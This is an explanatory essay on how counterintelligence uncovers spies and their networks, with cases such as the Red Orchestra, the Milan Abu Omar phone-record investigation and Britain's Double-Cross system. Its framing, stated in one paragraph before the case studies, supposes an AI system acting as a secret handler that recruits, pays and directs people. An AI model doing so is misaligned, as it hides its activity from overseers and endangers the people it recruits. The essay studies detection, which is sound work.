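# How counterintelligence uncovers recruited sources and their networks, and whether it would find people working for an AI

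## What counterintelligence looks for

Counterintelligence is the work of learning how rival intelligence services operate and using that knowledge against them. John Ehrman, a CIA officer who specialised in it, proposed a similarly broad definition in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2009). He reserved the word counterespionage for one part of the work, trying to uncover spies. Spy hunts are better known to outsiders than the rest of the work because they are the part that ends in court, though outsiders probably know less about them than the number of books on the subject suggests.

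### Sources, handlers and services

A spy is usually someone, such as an engineer, clerk or soldier, who already has access to something a foreign state wants, and is seldom an officer sent from abroad. A person recruited to pass information or do tasks in secret is called a source, and the intelligence service they work for is the sponsoring service. A handler directs, pays and communicates with the source on the service's behalf. According to a CIA paper on the psychology of leaking and espionage, the handler is usually a foreign intelligence officer trained for the job, who tries to keep the spy undetected and the information flowing. The paper adds that professional officers rarely deal for long with anonymous sources, partly for security and partly because they need to judge whether the information is true. Somebody in the sponsoring service therefore usually knows who the source is.

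Many sources are walk-ins, people who volunteer to spy without being approached by an intelligence service. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, examined 67 Americans who had begun espionage or related offences since 1990. Sixty per cent had volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services had recruited 60 per cent of the remainder, and family or friends had recruited the others. Only about a quarter of the 67 cases therefore fit the familiar picture of an intelligence officer who picks out a target and patiently recruits him.

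Moles and defectors matter especially to spy hunters because of where they have worked. A mole is a source inside a rival's intelligence or security service, and so can betray that service's sources and investigations. A defector leaves a service for the other side and tells it what he or she knows, which may include the names of spies or details that help to find them.

A service that runs several sources usually tries to limit what each one knows about the others, so that one arrest exposes only the few people the arrested person has met. This is called compartmentalization. Spy hunters also compartmentalize their own files, which can cause them to lose information. Officers often learn small facts about a rival service during operations that have some other purpose, and the 2009 CIA article describes how compartmentalization keeps these facts from being reported before the officers move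 to new posts.

Every connection between a source and a handler requires someone to act, and the act can leave a trace. Recruitment is easiest to detect when the source is a walk-in, because investigators watch the buildings that walk-ins approach. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) uses data on 139 Americans whom the US government had charged with spying. Since 1976, at least 16 of them had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer to sell it secrets. The FBI intercepted their approaches, met them, bought what they offered and then arrested them.

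Instructions and deliveries then need a channel, which has an address, a schedule or a place. One old device is the accommodation address, a postal address with no visible link to an intelligence service, where somebody holds or forwards the mail. The term appears in *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a Defense Department glossary edited by Mark Reagan, a retired US Army colonel. Once investigators learn of such an address, they take an interest in every letter sent to it. Deliveries also intrude on the source's daily life. *Treason 101*, a US government security-awareness page, lists material kept or prepared at home, journeys to signal sites at odd hours, and periods of stress that other people notice. The source then has to explain these away to a spouse or a colleague, or confide in them.

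Payment is a less dependable trace than people tend to assume. Taylor and Snow found that money was the main motive in 55.4 per cent of their cases, but they could identify only eleven people who had received $100,000 or more. (Many of the sums are unknown or are estimates.) In Herbig's more recent group, 68 per cent received nothing. Her group includes people who leaked to the public and people whom the authorities stopped before they had passed anything, and payment would be unlikely in either case. Even so, a search for unexplained wealth would have missed most of the group.

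### From a lead to an arrest

A case usually begins with a lead, a first sign that a spy exists, before anyone can name or charge that person. Suppose a defector reports that an American, whom he knows only by a cover name, gave his old service two secret documents, and that an officer flew to Vienna one May to meet this American. Prosecutors couldn't use that report, but investigators can use it to decide what to look for in their own records.

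Investigators list the people with access, which Reagan's glossary defines as the ability and opportunity to obtain knowledge of classified information. Perhaps 300 people could have read the first document and 200 the second, but only 40 could have read both, and six of those 40 were out of the country that May. Each new piece of evidence shortens the list, and investigators identify the source when only one name fits all of it.

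The method depends on the list being complete, and a list of a document's authorised readers can easily omit someone who came across the document by chance. William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee in the late 1970s, saw a classified document lying on a filing cabinet one night, stole it and sold it to the Soviet embassy in Greece, as Taylor and Snow recount. The fragments may also be false. Reagan's glossary quotes the intelligence historian Nigel West, who saw some evidence that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, planted misleading clues to draw Western mole hunts away from its most valuable sources.

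These investigations are slow. According to the 2009 CIA article, it took nine years to find Aldrich Ames, a mole in the CIA, and about 15 to find Robert Hanssen, a mole in the FBI. The article describes a team of analysts, lawyers, financial investigators and psychologists who work through files and piece together fragments of information, with much frustration.

After investigators identify a suspect, they usually wait to make an arrest until they have evidence that a court can hear. A Swedish case shows how far apart the stages can be. According to the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage*, the country's Security Service had been investigating since 2017, under the direction of prosecutors, when two men were detained in September and November 2021. One of them had worked for the Security Service itself and for the armed forces.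 The Stockholm City Court convicted both in January 2023 and sentenced one to life imprisonment. The Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023) reports that the court found the spying for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had lasted ten years. More than four of those years may have passed before the investigation opened. Much of the indictment is confidential, so outsiders can date the stages but can't see most of what moved the case from one to the next.

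A service that has found a spy does not have to arrest him immediately. It can leave him in place and watch him, hoping to learn who handles him and how, or it can turn him into a double agent, who appears to work for one service while its opponent controls him. While it waits, however, he may continue to hand over information. Arresting him can also produce intelligence, because most arrested spies confess, according to the CIA article, and interrogators then learn a great deal about the sponsoring service.

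### Why a name is not yet a case

The gap between knowing and proving exists mainly because the service often will not reveal its best evidence. If a mole in the rival's headquarters supplied the name, explaining publicly how investigators got it could get the mole killed. If investigators read the rival's messages, using them at trial would show the rival that it needed to change its codes. Prosecutors tried Julius Rosenberg, the American whom the Soviet Union used to obtain atomic secrets, without mentioning the most damaging evidence against him, because disclosing it would have compromised sensitive methods. Taylor and Snow cite his case to explain gaps in their own data. They say that, to protect sources and methods, the government may withhold for years information that could change how scholars see a case.

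The same difficulty arises well before a trial, when investigators want a warrant to tap a telephone. Taylor and Snow list three objections that kept the US government from asking ordinary courts for one. The application would publicise the secret and the fact of its loss. It would also confirm to the buyer that the secret was genuine, which a service that buys secrets can't easily tell from inventions or plants. And it might expose how the investigators had learned of the matter. Until 1978, the government instead used surveillance on the president's authority without a warrant, but courts often threw out the evidence it produced.

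Congress tried to close the gap with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, which created a special court that hears such requests in secret and under a less demanding standard than in criminal cases. Attorneys general had approved an average of 177 warrantless national security surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974. The new court approved an average of 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. Taylor and Snow credit the law with much of the rise in American espionage prosecutions in the 1980s. The law probably helped, but we can't tell from these numbers how much. The court's orders cover foreign powers as well as suspected Americans, and, as Taylor and Snow acknowledge, the Carter administration had decided at about the same time to prosecute spies more vigorously.

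FISA also led to a new obstacle that American officials called "the wall", a separation between intelligence work and criminal investigation that resulted from certain interpretations of the act and of earlier case law (*An Assessment of the Evolution and Oversight of Defense Counterintelligence Activities*, 2009). Intelligence investigators could therefore have information that they could not freely share with the people building the prosecution.

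In practice, investigators collect a second body of evidence that they are willing to show in court. They follow the suspect, search his house, or wait for him to make a delivery. According to Taylor and Snow, this took nearly a year in the Ames case. The FBI had identified him by March 1993 and arrested him in February 1994. Undercover meetings can produce evidence faster. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, offered radar secrets for $25,000 to a man who he thought was a KGB officer but who worked for the FBI. The FBI could describe the meeting to a jury without revealing any source in Moscow.

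Investigators sometimes settle on the wrong person, which is a better reason for demanding proof than legal formality. A French court convicted Alfred Dreyfus, an artillery officer of Jewish ancestry, of treason in 1894, and he did not clear his name until 1906. Ehrman (2024), in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, puts this affair first among the things new counterintelligence officers should study. He calls the profession one of "unending doubt and ambiguity", in which some questions go unanswered for decades.

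### Where leads come from

Six detection routes account for most of the well-documented cases:

- A source inside the sponsoring service, or a defector from it, names the spy or supplies fragments that lead to the name.
- Intercepted communications reveal that a source exists and sometimes who it is.
- Money shows up as spending that the person's known income cannot explain.
- Relatives and colleagues report what they have seen or what the spy has told them.
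- A double agent meets the rival's handlers and learns how they work and what they want.
- A spy whom the authorities have already caught confesses and points to others.

By one count, sources and defectors matter most. *Treason 101* credits them with about half the arrests of Americans who held a security clearance, and concludes that a spy's cleverness is no protection against what officers of the other service know. The figure is old, and it omits people without clearances. Ehrman wrote in 2009 that double agents are seldom worth the effort, a view he had absorbed early in his career. He withdrew it in 2024 after studying more cases, in many of which the CIA had been the victim.

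All such rankings include only spies who were caught and whose cases became known. Nobody knows how many spies there are, so a route that led to half of the arrests does not necessarily find half of all spies. In 1996 US authorities arrested Robert Lipka, a former employee of the National Security Agency, 30 years after he had left the agency; a count made in 1995 would have missed him. Taylor and Snow noticed that many people in their data were clumsy, and worried that a careful spy might be very hard to catch. Their list also omits some spies whom the authorities had found, including William Weisband of the National Security Agency, because the government considered a prosecution for espionage too sensitive. Cases that depended on the best-protected methods are presumably the most likely to be omitted for this reason. A service that found a spy through its own mole also has a strong reason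 to let the public credit an alert colleague.

The record is also geographically narrow. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) says that earlier research consists mostly of single-case studies, mainly American and British, and that little is known about how European spies were caught. Jonsson's own earlier count found 62 people in publicly known cases and 42 convictions between 2010 and 2021, which he considered a small part of the total (Swedish Defence Research Agency, *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe*, 2022). A newer study from the same agency covers 70 convicted people in 20 countries, and many more cases are suspected to have gone unreported (Nordic Defence Sector, *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex*). Of the 70, 47 had links to Russia (Science Norway, *How spies are recruited in Europe*), so even this wider sample mostly shows how Russia's sources get caught.

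In all these cases the handler was a human working for a service run by humans. An AI system could in principle take the handler's place, recruiting or hiring people, giving them instructions and paying them to do tasks in secret. How well would each of the six routes still lead investigators to those people?

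## The Red Orchestra: radio direction finding and records of who contacted whom

The Red Orchestra was the German name for a group of Soviet spy networks in western Europe before and during the Second World War. German counterintelligence officers called a secret transmitter a *Kapelle*, or band, and red stood for Moscow. The Germans' first lead was a radio signal they could not read. Much of what outsiders know of the case comes from two accounts, which disagree on some important points. The CIA's *The Rote Kapelle* (1979) is a history based mainly on statements by captured Soviet officers. ASA Review's *The War in the Ether* (1952) is a US Army translation of a German signals account.

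Leopold Trepper, who directed Soviet military intelligence work in western Europe, settled in Brussels in 1939 as a businessman in the raincoat trade. When the Germans occupied Belgium, he moved to Paris and left the Belgian network to Victor Sukolov. Sukolov posed as a Uruguayan and founded a trading company, Simexco, that did good business with the occupiers. In Berlin, Harro Schulze-Boysen, an air force lieutenant in the Air Ministry, and Arvid Harnack, a senior civil servant, led anti-Nazi groups that also passed information to Moscow.

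These people could send their reports through Soviet embassies and trade missions until June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and those offices closed. The Berlin groups had a radio set that could reach Moscow, but it soon broke down, so couriers carried much of their material to Brussels. Sukolov's transmitter there was probably also Trepper's only link from Paris to Moscow, so one station now sent the reports of networks in three countries. According to the CIA history, its operator, Mikhail Makarov, had more messages than he could handle, and Moscow sent him an assistant and a cipher clerk.

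### Finding the house

German monitoring stations picked up the Brussels signal within a week of the invasion, on 26 or 28 June depending on the account. For months they couldn't tell where it came from.

Direction finding uses a receiver whose antenna picks up signals better from some directions than from others. The operator turns the antenna while the transmitter is sending. With a simple loop, the signal fades almost to nothing when the flat face of the loop points at the transmitter, and the operator can find this quietest point by ear more exactly than the loudest one. The antenna's angle gives a bearing, which is a line on the map that passes through the transmitter. A second station some distance away takes its own bearing on the same transmission, and the two lines cross at the transmitter. A third station provides a check, though in practice the three lines rarely meet at a point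 and instead enclose a small triangle.

That triangle grows with distance from the transmitter. A one-degree error puts the line about 9 km off at a range of 500 km, but only about 17 m off at 1 km. Shortwave bearings are often worse, because the signal reaches distant receivers by reflecting off the upper atmosphere. Distant stations can therefore locate the city, but finding the house requires new bearings from nearby streets, usually taken with a receiver in a van.

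Direction finders can take a bearing only while a transmitter is sending, so a station that transmits often gives them more chances. By November 1941 the Germans were sure the transmitter was in Brussels. Henry Piepe, an officer of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, narrowed the search to the Etterbeek district, and on 12 December the close-range search led to a house in the rue des Attrébates. Early the next morning the Germans raided it and caught the assistant operator while he was transmitting. They also arrested the cipher clerk and the housekeeper, and then Makarov when he walked in a day later.

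Trepper also came to the house. His papers as a businessman from France were so convincing that the Germans let him go, and he warned everyone he could reach. Sukolov left for France within days. The Germans took most of another year to catch the two men.

Direction finding had taken five and a half months to find one address. The raid there yielded far more than an operator and a radio set because the network used the house for more than transmitting. According to the ASA Review account, it also served as lodging and as a calling point for sources, and the cipher clerk worked there, so her papers were there too.

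### The message with the Berlin addresses

The searchers found about 500 enciphered messages. To encipher a message, the clerk turned text from an ordinary book into digits and added them to the message, so the Germans needed to know which book the clerk had used. They nearly lost the chance to find out because the Abwehr office in Brussels refused, "for security reasons", to go on working with the radio specialists and gave up the house, whose library then disappeared.

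Accounts differ on how the Germans then broke the code. In the ASA Review version, the radio specialists noticed a half-destroyed worksheet among the photographs of the seized papers. They persuaded the housekeeper to give them the titles of eight or nine books, and bought copies. After six weeks on the worksheet, they recovered one short sentence of the key. It contained the name "Proctor", which was also the name of a character in one of the novels. The CIA history instead credits Johann Wenzel, a second Brussels operator whom the Germans caught in the summer of 1942, and reports that the codes he gave up under interrogation helped them read almost all of Sukolov's traffic. Both versions may be partly right, since the Germans could have read some messages with the book and the rest with Wenzel's help. The German signals account naturally favours the codebreakers, while the other version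 relies on prisoners and interrogators, who had their own reasons to distort the story.

Nobody disputes what the messages contained. In August 1941 Moscow told Sukolov to look up Ilse Stoebe, a Soviet source, and gave him her street address in Berlin. A German station in Prague recorded that message the day Moscow sent it, but nobody read it for a year. In October Moscow instructed Sukolov to go to Berlin and find out why the groups couldn't make radio contact. That message gave names and addresses, including Schulze-Boysen's.

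Taking bearings on a transmitter in Brussels could not have identified someone working in the Air Ministry. Identifying that person depended on Moscow's decision to send names and addresses by radio, which the ASA Review account treats as a gross breach of the most elementary rules. Moscow made that decision under pressure. The war had begun before the radio schedules were ready, the Berlin sets and the Moscow station were no longer in sync, and Sukolov had no other way to learn where to go.

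The addresses were old by the time anyone could read them. One of the homes had changed hands, and investigators searched for a long time before they found a lead. Another address led to Schulze-Boysen. The Gestapo, the secret police, delayed arresting him and watched whom he met. They saw him meet Harnack at regular times, and the messages had mentioned an "Arvid", which was Harnack's first name. This is basic link analysis, in which investigators start with one person they are sure of, map that person's contacts, and look for names that also appear elsewhere.

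According to the CIA history, the searchers also reportedly found a message in Wenzel's flat about 2,500 German aircraft at Stalingrad that had no fuel, which only three people in Berlin knew, including Schulze-Boysen. The story fits the dates badly, because the fighting had not reached the city when the Germans caught Wenzel. If it were true, it would illustrate how investigators can narrow a list of suspects to those who had access to the leaked information.

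The Gestapo arrested Schulze-Boysen on 30 August 1942, Harnack's group and Stoebe in September, and Rudolf von Scheliha, a diplomat who had sold information to Moscow since 1937, on 29 October. It arrested 118 people in Berlin. Official records list 41 beheadings, eight hangings and two suicides. These figures are a poor measure of how many spies the method found, because many of the prisoners belonged to a resistance movement as much as to a spy network, and the Gestapo did not need proof of espionage to arrest someone's friends. The German parliament overturned the treason verdicts in 2009.

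### The second transmitter and the forger's friend

After the raid the surviving members of the Belgian network lay low. In May 1942, at a meeting arranged by Moscow, Trepper handed them over to Konstantin Jeffremov, a Soviet officer who had run a largely separate network from Brussels since 1939. Wenzel had probably been sending messages for Jeffremov since late 1940, and by early 1942 he was working only now and then. He now agreed to work full time for the enlarged group. German direction finders noticed the new activity in June. Police and troops stormed his station, after a brief exchange of fire, on the night of 29 June. (The CIA history also gives 30 July, but the June date fits better, because the capture set off events that led to Jeffremov's arrest on 22 July.)

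The first search took from June to December, and the second took at most two months after Wenzel went back to full-time work. The Germans had presumably improved with practice. But his earlier, lighter traffic had apparently escaped them for more than a year, so the equipment can't fully explain the speed of the second search.

By then the Abwehr also had an informer, Charles Mathieu. Abraham Rajchmann, who forged documents for the network, had come to rely on Mathieu for supplies. Mathieu even had one of the network's spare radio sets hidden at his house. Trepper was suspicious of him. According to the CIA's chronology, Trepper repeatedly ordered Rajchmann to break off the contact and Rajchmann ignored him, but according to the Abwehr's own report, Rajchmann talked Trepper out of his suspicions.

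After Wenzel's arrest Jeffremov needed a new identity. Rajchmann ordered the papers from Mathieu, the Abwehr produced them, and the Germans arrested Jeffremov about 500 metres from where he had collected them. He broke under what the Abwehr report calls severe interrogation and gave up his cipher and his schedule of meetings. Within days the Germans had two more members of the group. One of them, Maurice Peper, linked the group to a network in the Netherlands, and in August he led the Germans to its chief in an Amsterdam restaurant. They arrested Rajchmann in September and his mistress, Malvina Gruber, in October. Both agreed to cooperate, and the Germans then used them in Paris against Trepper's network.

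The Germans had meanwhile left Simexco open and monitored its post and telephones. The partners grew nervous and warned one another over the monitored lines. The Germans raided the company in November 1942. That month, with Trepper and Sukolov in custody, the Gestapo set up a special unit in Paris to run what remained. *Rote Kapelle*, a British file on the case, counts at least seven major Soviet networks that the Germans penetrated.

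Radio direction finding gave the Germans both of their breakthroughs in Brussels, but after July 1942 nearly every new arrest came from information given by an informer or a prisoner. The merger of Jeffremov's and Sukolov's groups in May 1942 made this much easier. The groups had already overlapped slightly, but now a single arrest could lead the Germans to members of both, and to people in the Netherlands.

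### Sending from captured radios

In August 1942 the Germans began transmitting from captured stations as if the operators were still free, to mislead Moscow. The arrests in Belgium and the Netherlands gave them four such stations between August and October. Either the captured operator or a German substitute keyed the messages.

The CIA thought it unlikely that any of the four had deceived Moscow. On the day the Germans arrested Wenzel, they also arrested Germaine Schneider, the network's best courier, but released her after she convinced them she was only his mistress. She went straight to Paris and told Trepper about the arrests. Wenzel escaped in November and, according to one report, got a warning to the Soviet embassy in London.

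The radio sets captured in Germany may have worked better for a time. On 23 October 1942 a Soviet bomber dropped a parachutist, Heinrich Koenen, with orders to find Stoebe and transmit von Scheliha's information. Stoebe had been in a cell for six weeks, so the mission at least suggests that Moscow had not learned of her arrest. The Gestapo arrested Koenen within three days and were still using his radio a year later.

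### What the pattern of messages gave away

Well before the Germans could read the messages, they had learned a good deal from traffic analysis, which means drawing conclusions from the pattern of messages instead of their content. Each station identifies itself with a call sign, keeps to certain times and frequencies, and exchanges messages with particular partners. A listener who logs this can tell which station gives the orders, how many others answer to it, and when something is about to happen. According to the ASA Review account, the Germans knew of some 25 secret Soviet radio stations in Europe in May 1941. In June the network they had named after its Moscow control station grew to 78 radio links, and in August they intercepted at least 600 messages on it.

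German listeners could not tell from the pattern what the network was for. They had followed an earlier version of it since the 1930s and had decided that the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties, used it to steer propaganda. They learned during the war that it belonged to Soviet intelligence.

Three transmitters near Lake Geneva show the limits of the method even better. The Germans heard them from June 1941, knew roughly where they were, and soon worked out that they belonged to Soviet military espionage, but could not send a raiding party into neutral Switzerland. They got their first clue to the cipher from Sukolov after his arrest in 1942, but according to the same account they could not read the messages until the summer of 1944. By then the Swiss police had arrested the main radio operators, in October and November 1943. The messages had carried high-level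 German military information to Moscow through the decisive battles of the war.

### The same analysis with telephone records

Mobile phone networks routinely produce records of this kind, called metadata. The operator's logs show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, and which cell (the small area served by one antenna) each phone was using. Wartime listeners had to be tuned in during a transmission, but police can ask a phone company for its logs afterwards, for as long as it keeps them.

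One of the fullest public accounts of how this works concerns a CIA team. On 17 February 2003 Osama Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar who had asylum in Italy, disappeared from a street in Milan. A 2005 order by a Milan judge, published in English as Tribunale di Milano (2017), reconstructs the investigation. A witness had seen a man with a mobile phone stop an Arab man beside a van and check his papers, so prosecutors requested the phone logs from cell towers around the street. The first warrant gave the date as 17 March by mistake, and the police examined calls from the wrong day. Meanwhile, American authorities had falsely told the Italians that Abu Omar had gone to the Balkans. The case had almost stopped by April 2004, when wiretaps from terrorism investigations recorded Abu Omar calling from Egypt. He described being seized, taken to an American base and flown out.

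The logs for the correct day contained a group of phones that had called one another 62 times, nearly always very briefly and most often around the time of the abduction. Investigators eventually linked more than 40 numbers. They shared several features:

- The SIM cards from one operator, TIM, had all gone into service between November 2002 and January 2003.
- Nearly all the numbers went dead soon after the abduction, mostly between 18 and 20 February.
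- Most of the cards were in the names of people or companies with no part in the affair. One uninvolved Romanian man appeared as the owner of six.
- In the preceding weeks almost all the phones had been on the route that Abu Omar usually walked to his mosque.

Very few strangers would share all four of these features, though each has innocent explanations. Many people buy a new SIM card in December or walk down the same street every morning.

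After the abduction, nine of the phones moved from cell to cell along the motorway to Aviano, an air base used by the US Air Force, and arrived about five hours later. On the way, one of them called the phone of the base's American head of security three times. Toll records showed two vans and a car making the same journey at matching times. Another phone in the group had called Robert Seldon Lady, the CIA's chief in Milan, four times that day. Two weeks later, Lady's phone was in Egypt.

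The investigators still had to identify the people using the telephones, which they did mainly through hotels. Members of the group had stayed at the same hotels in Milan, La Spezia and Florence, and had paid by credit card. Two of the cards had the same first 14 digits out of 16. The New York Times' *Italy Convicts 23 Americans for C.I.A. Renditions* reports that the officers used false names, so some of the names in the file may not belong to real people. The judge considered one name genuine, because a woman had registered a phone under what the court took to be her real identity.

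The shared cards and hotel bills came from the team's own carelessness, and without them the Italians might have had a convincing diagram of the phones without knowing who used them. The diagram itself depended less on carelessness, because a team that coordinates by phone leaves a cluster of calls in the logs even if it encrypts the conversations. But the investigators could find the cluster only because they knew where and when to look, thanks to a frightened witness and Abu Omar's family.

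Shared details like these can also connect two investigations that began separately. If two sources have the same telephone number or postal address for a handler, investigators who search one source's home have a lead to the other, even if the two have never met.

The identifications in Milan led to convictions, but nobody was punished. The trial court convicted 23 of the 26 Americans charged, in their absence, and acquitted the other three, partly because of diplomatic immunity (PBS, *In Italy, Judge Convicts 23 Americans in CIA Kidnapping Case*). Italy's highest court upheld the 23 convictions in September 2012 (ANSA, *Human rights court condemns Italy on CIA snatch*, 2016). An appeal court then convicted the other three (CounterVortex), so Lexploria's case summary lists 26 convictions. Italy requested the extradition of at most one of those convicted, and its presidents pardoned several.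 The European Court of Human Rights found in *Nasr and Ghali v. Italy* (2016) that the Italian government had used state secrecy to ensure that those responsible did not have to answer for their actions.

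## Double agents: the Duquesne ring, the Double-Cross system and Cuba

In Brussels and Milan, investigators pieced networks together from the outside, using radio bearings and phone logs. A service that controls one of its rival's sources can learn much of the same information from the rival's own handlers. To use a source, a handler has to send names of people to contact, money, codes and questions. A contact's name identifies someone, and money has to come from a person or an account. A code shows how the rival protects its messages. The questions show what the rival doesn't know, and if it suddenly stops asking one, it may have lost interest or found the answer elsewhere.

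### William Sebold's office in New York

William Sebold, a German-born American who had worked for an aircraft company in San Diego, was visiting his family in Germany in 1939 when the Abwehr pressed him into spying. *The First Victory* (Batvinis, 2020) reports that the Abwehr stole his passport and threatened his mother's safety if he refused. *Nazi Spies in America!* (Lebovic, *Humanities*, 2024) says it threatened to tell the American authorities about an old smuggling conviction that he had hidden when he immigrated. In both accounts, Sebold told an American consulate about the approach before he sailed, and the FBI met his ship in New York on 8 February 1940.

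Sebold carried five tiny photographs in the back of his watch. The FBI read them under a magnifying glass and found plans for a radio and instructions for three people in New York, among them Everett Roeder, an engineer at the Sperry Gyroscope Company, and Frederick Duquesne, an ageing adventurer who had hated the British since the Boer War. Some of Sebold's cash was for Roeder, and he also had orders to contact Herman Lang, who worked for the maker of the Norden bombsight, one of America's most secret weapons. The FBI therefore had four names before it had investigated anyone, and within weeks Sebold had won the trust of all four. One FBI officer recalled that the story had seemed preposterous, because the Germans had identified their other spies to a man who did not want to be one.

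The FBI built the radio station on Long Island, made contact with Hamburg in May 1940, and wrote and sent messages in Sebold's name. Batvinis counts more than 700 messages in both directions over 14 months. The FBI's *The Duquesne Spy Ring* gives more than 300 messages sent and 200 received over 16 months. Fourteen months fits the dates better, since the arrests came at the end of June 1941.

Sebold's handlers in Hamburg wanted monthly figures for aircraft production and shipments of planes to Britain, as well as the routes and sailing times of convoys. Sebold had to send back something true or lose his credibility, so a secret committee decided what the Germans could have. It released some accurate convoy details, but only after the ships had had time to change course.

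The Abwehr also had trouble paying its sources in America and asked Sebold for ideas. He suggested a sham business, the Diesel Research Company, whose New York bank account could receive money from a German-controlled firm. From November 1940 he was both the radio link and the paymaster. Sources came to his office to hand over material and collect cash, while the FBI filmed them from the next room. One of them brought dynamite and detonators. A meeting with a Japanese naval officer led the FBI to an official at the Japanese consulate who handled the navy's payments.

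According to Batvinis, these visitors belonged to four rings that had operated independently. Lebovic blames the Germans for failing to keep the rings separate. That is fair, but the FBI had helped connect them by offering a radio and a payment service that all four needed. The Brussels transmitter had linked separate Soviet networks in much the same way, though the Germans had done nothing to cause it.

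The FBI arrested 33 people. Nineteen pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the other 14 in December 1941. An appeals court later overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, a former Ford manager who had compiled reports on the aircraft industry from magazines, technical catalogues and exhibits at the World's Fair. Hand (1945) wrote for the court in *United States v. Heine* that people could lawfully send abroad whatever they could lawfully publish at home. The court upheld Heine's other conviction, for conspiring to work for a foreign government without registering.

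Historians disagree about how much the case achieved. Batvinis believes it broke German espionage in the United States for the rest of the war. Lebovic thinks there was little to break, because Germany had never given American operations priority and relied on amateurs. Duquesne took some of his intelligence about gas masks from the *New York Times*. Another member's friend built a radio so openly that the man who sold him the parts reported him to the FBI. Carelessness would probably have exposed several of these people without Sebold. Lang's case is the best evidence that Sebold mattered, because Germany had had the bombsight's secrets since 1938 and the FBI apparently learned who had passed them only when Sebold arrived with Lang's name.

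### Undercover buyers

A service that has no turned source can have one of its own officers play the handler. The FBI did this with at least 16 Americans who offered secrets to the Soviet embassy. Taylor and Snow describe the case of Daniel Richardson, an American soldier who lost his post as a tank instructor in August 1987 because he was always late. Soon afterwards, he telephoned the embassy. The FBI intercepted the call, and its officers posed as the KGB and arranged a meeting. Richardson brought a training manual and circuitry from an M-1 tank.

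Some volunteers took even less effort to find. One threw a package of classified papers over the wall of the Soviet embassy in Washington with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which took it away. Robert Haguewood told a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

The method works because a volunteer has usually never met a real intelligence officer and has little to compare the false one with. His inexperience also means he knows no handler or other source, so the case seldom leads beyond his arrest. Taylor and Snow write that the FBI met all 16, but their data would not include a volunteer whom it missed and never caught. Reaching sources who already have a handler requires someone the handler trusts.

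### The Double-Cross system

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, ran many double agents in what became known as the Double-Cross system. John Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised their messages. His internal report of 1945, which the government later let him publish as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), claims that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

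The British found many of the spies by reading German messages. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* explains that codebreakers could decrypt Enigma traffic, which MI5 and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, used to identify arriving spies. Interrogators then decided who might be useful. Some spies had wanted to help Britain all along. Others cooperated to save their lives, and a few seem to have enjoyed deception and not cared whom they deceived. If a captured spy refused or died, the British could still transmit in his name, as the Germans did when they used captured radios to transmit to Moscow.

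Running one double agent took a lot of staff. A parachutist who changed sides might need a case officer (the MI5 officer in charge of him), a radio operator, two guards, someone with a car to gather his information, and a housekeeper. The Germans unknowingly helped pay for this by sending about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945.

Every message needed written approval. From January 1941 Masterman's group, the Twenty Committee, met weekly to decide what information the Germans could have. (Twenty in Roman numerals is XX, a double cross.) The committee weighed the harm a true answer might do against the later value of a source the Germans believed. It also compared the sources' reports, because the Germans would distrust sources who contradicted each other and might distrust those who agreed too closely.

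Most of what the sources sent was true, often for months or years. Germany could check reports against aerial photographs, newspapers and prisoners' statements, and a source who had been right many times could be believed when he lied about something important. MI5 also made its sources do what they claimed to have done, because a German officer might later question them face to face in a neutral country. Few people can invent a journey or an acquaintance in enough detail to withstand such questioning. If the Germans told a source to look at factories in Wolverhampton, he went there if possible, or someone went for him. If he claimed to have a helper, he met a real person who played the part.

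The Germans' questions were valuable in themselves. For example, when the Germans stopped asking about beach defences, the British could infer that they had dropped their invasion plans. The answers could also influence German decisions. In 1943 MI5's source Bronx praised Britain's preparations for gas warfare, to suggest that Germany would lose by starting it. The largest deception came in 1944, when Garbo, a Spanish volunteer, and other controlled sources helped convince the German command that the main Allied landing would come near Calais rather than in Normandy.

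German spymasters often gave a new spy an emergency contact in Britain. Early in the war, MI5 already controlled almost all of these contacts, so a spy who turned to one for help exposed himself to MI5. The system also kept some spies from coming. The committee's first instructions, quoted by HistoryNet, included making the enemy feel "that the ground is covered" so that it would not send more.

The Americans used the same approach in France. In July 1944 intercepts and a former handler led them to Juan Frutos, a Spaniard who had reported on Cherbourg's port for the Abwehr since 1935. He agreed to cooperate and was transmitting by radio again within three weeks. A month later another German source, whom the Americans had been looking for, contacted Frutos. They arrested this man, who led them to Jean Senouque in a nearby port. The Allies then uncovered a network that an Abwehr officer named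 Kaulen had recruited along the French coast. Kaulen came to meet Senouque in April 1945 and died when soldiers tried to capture him. According to Cowden, Kaulen's written instructions showed the Americans that they controlled his entire network in France.

### How far Masterman's claim holds

Masterman restricts his claim to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the Allied return in 1944. For most of that time, travellers from the Continent could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal, which made spies much easier to pick out. Before June 1940 a German could still visit England to discuss the sale of a patent bandage, as one of MI5's later sources had done, and after the Allies landed in France there was again too much traffic to check everyone. The claim also covers only spies, one of six channels through which Masterman says Germany learned about Britain. MI5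 did not control the other five, which were aerial photography, radio interception, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies.

Within those limits the evidence is good. Intercepted messages showed that the controlled sources' reports reached Berlin and that Berlin believed them. Few competing reports had the same effect. The main exceptions came from a man code-named Ostro, who worked from Lisbon. Masterman was describing his own side's success, but German records that the Allies examined after the war supported his account. They revealed only one Abwehr spy in Britain whom MI5 had missed, and he had killed himself.

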